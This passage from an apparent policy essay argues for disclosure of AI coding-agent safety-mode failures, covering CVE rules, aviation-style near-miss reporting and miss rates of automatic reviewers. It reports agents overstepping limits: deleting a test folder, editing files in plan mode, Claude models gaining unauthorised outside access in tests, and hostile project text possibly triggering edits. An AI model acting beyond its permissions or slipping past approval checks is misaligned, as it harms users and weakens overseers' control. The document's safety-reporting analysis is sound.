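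Numbering authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors that assign numbers for their own products. OpenAI (2025), for example, assigns numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders report. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the vendor usually gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, another authority assigns the number.

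Several failures of Claude Code's protections have CVE numbers, including the flaws in its approval prompt described earlier. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists another, from May 2026, in how versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 decided whether to trust a folder. But according to Vulners, one authority withdrew a CVE number because Anthropic had documented the behaviour and warned users to rely on it only in trusted folders. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* is labelled "Disputed".

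The table shows how the rules would probably apply to failures of safety modes.

| Failure | Relevant part of the rules | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A bug lets hostile text run a command without the approval prompt | Someone can exploit the weakness to cause harm | Number |
| Auto mode's reviewer wrongly allows a deletion | Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally doesn't count | No number |
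| Codex deletes tests/legacy inside its workspace | Authorities may exclude well-documented, widely known defaults | No number |
| Claude Code edits files in plan mode because bypass permissions is available | Documented changes that a user makes to the settings shouldn't count | No number |
| Cursor's agent edits files in Plan mode | Behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy can count | Unclear |

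The Cursor case is unclear because the agent did more than it should have without anyone attacking the user. But if an agent sometimes edits files in plan mode by accident, an attacker could perhaps cause those edits deliberately by putting hostile text in a project, which would look much more like a vulnerability. Under the rules, authorities should also assign a number when they can't reach a clear decision, and should not refuse one solely because the product uses AI.

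A CVE record would have helped Cursor's users because it must name an affected product and should name the versions that fix the flaw. Cursor's forum replies did not name those versions.

The exception for imperfect techniques depends on how the protection works, so it shouldn't cover every failure just because Cursor describes all its run modes as "best-effort guardrails". A harness check that is meant to refuse every edit is not inherently imperfect, so if it lets one through, it has a bug. An instruction to a model is inherently imperfect, so its failures may fall outside the programme.

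A vendor that enforces plan mode in the harness can receive CVE numbers for bugs in that enforcement, while a vendor that only tells the model not to edit may receive none. Customers who compared the two products by CVE count would pick the one with weaker protection.

CVE numbers therefore make sense for failures of fixed limits, but not for each wrong decision by an automatic reviewer. No update can fix every wrong decision, and participants at the July forum already found their workload hard to sustain. Users learn much more about a reviewer from its miss rate than from individual CVEs. If a limit is advisory, a plain statement of that is more useful to them than a list of the times a model ignored it.

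### Near misses and the example of aviation

A CVE number identifies a flaw, so users can't learn from it about near misses or harmful events that involved no flaw. Ezell and colleagues point to aviation, healthcare and industry, which collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

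Aviation also has a standard way of classifying causes, with four levels according to Ezell and colleagues. In the tests/legacy case, the unsafe act is the deletion. The conditions that led to it include a vague request and a misleading folder name. The supervision failure might be that the user had turned off prompts, and the organisational cause might be the vendor's decision to leave changes inside the project unreviewed. A report that covered only the first level would attribute the deletion to the model and omit three other levels at which another deletion could be prevented.

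Near-miss reporting should carry over well to AI agents. When a reviewer blocks a dangerous deletion or a user stops an agent that has started editing in plan mode, the vendor learns what agents attempt and nothing is lost. Near misses also far outnumber disasters, so a vendor could spot a pattern before anyone loses a database.

Relying on people to notice problems would work less well for agents than it does in aviation. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have come too close, but an agent's user may find out about a problem much later or never. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month, and the developer discovered this six months later from a $2,400 bill. The vendor or the user's own machine may have a log of what happened, so reporting on agents should depend more on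 automatic records than aviation reporting does.

Ezell and colleagues ask for records that include activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what reports of attacks on agents should contain, and finds that no standard for such reports exists. The list includes how much autonomy the agent had at the time and how much it could have had. Recording the first would have shown what mode Cursor was in, which was the main question about PocketOS.

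*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and link later reports to the first. In the PocketOS incident, an initial report could have listed the data as lost and the mode as unknown, and a follow-up could have recorded the recovery.

Anthropic's incident reports show why follow-ups matter. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. The first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found partly because they were gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Publishing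 the size of each search lets readers judge how thorough it was.

### Objections to disclosure

Publishing details of a failure may help attackers. This is a serious concern for automatic reviewers, because vendors can't fully patch them, so a published attack that got past one might keep working. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that incident reports could leak private data and that attackers might target the reporting system. But disclosing a miss rate, a list of exceptions or a warning that plan mode sometimes edits files would give attackers little help. Many of the failures in this area are also accidents that don't involve an attacker.

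Vendors that have to delay publishing details of a safety-mode failure could borrow a method that Anthropic (2026) uses for flaws its models find in other organisations' software. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. When it later publishes the finding, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, so publishing everything at once would have exposed a lot of unrepaired software. Vendors using this method could still leave some failures out.

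Published rates are also easy to game. A vendor could lower its reviewer's miss rate by blocking nearly everything, but this would show if it also had to publish the false-block rate on the same tasks. A vendor could also test the reviewer only on obviously dangerous commands. That is harder to prevent, but an outside tester could keep some tasks secret, as Trajectory Labs did before its test for Anthropic. Even a flattering rate is more useful than none if the vendor describes the test well enough for others to criticise it.

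Most of the six disclosures are a few sentences that the developers could write from memory, so small vendors that can't hire a thousand testers could still publish them. Only the rates require real work, and only vendors that sell an automatic reviewer would need to publish those. Dhuri's independent comparison of four agents shows that testing doesn't require a large company. Still, it would be reasonable to expect more from Anthropic or OpenAI than from the maintainers of a free tool.

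Figures go out of date quickly, so vendors should print the version and date beside them. Updating the figures can take little work. Yang and colleagues resubmitted recorded actions to reviewers without running the actions again, and Anthropic could do the same with its 52 actions whenever it changes the reviewer. A vendor that hasn't repeated the test can mark the figure as applying to an older version.

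The objection I find hardest to answer is that disclosure makes a vendor look worse than rivals that publish nothing. Critics can quote Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode, but Cursor has published no miss rate for them to quote. In the AI Agent Index, Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety categories, but it is also one of eight products with known incidents, so a careless reader could conclude that it is among the least safe.

 

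Disclosing weaknesses has some benefits for vendors. A clear warning can help a vendor defend itself against a regulator, and publishing the 17% figure did not stop Anthropic from making auto mode the default five months later. Buyers can also encourage disclosure by treating a missing figure as unknown rather than zero. But these incentives haven't been enough so far, since 25 of the 30 products in the index came with no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. A common requirement would remove most of the penalty for disclosing, because every vendor would have an unflattering number to publish.
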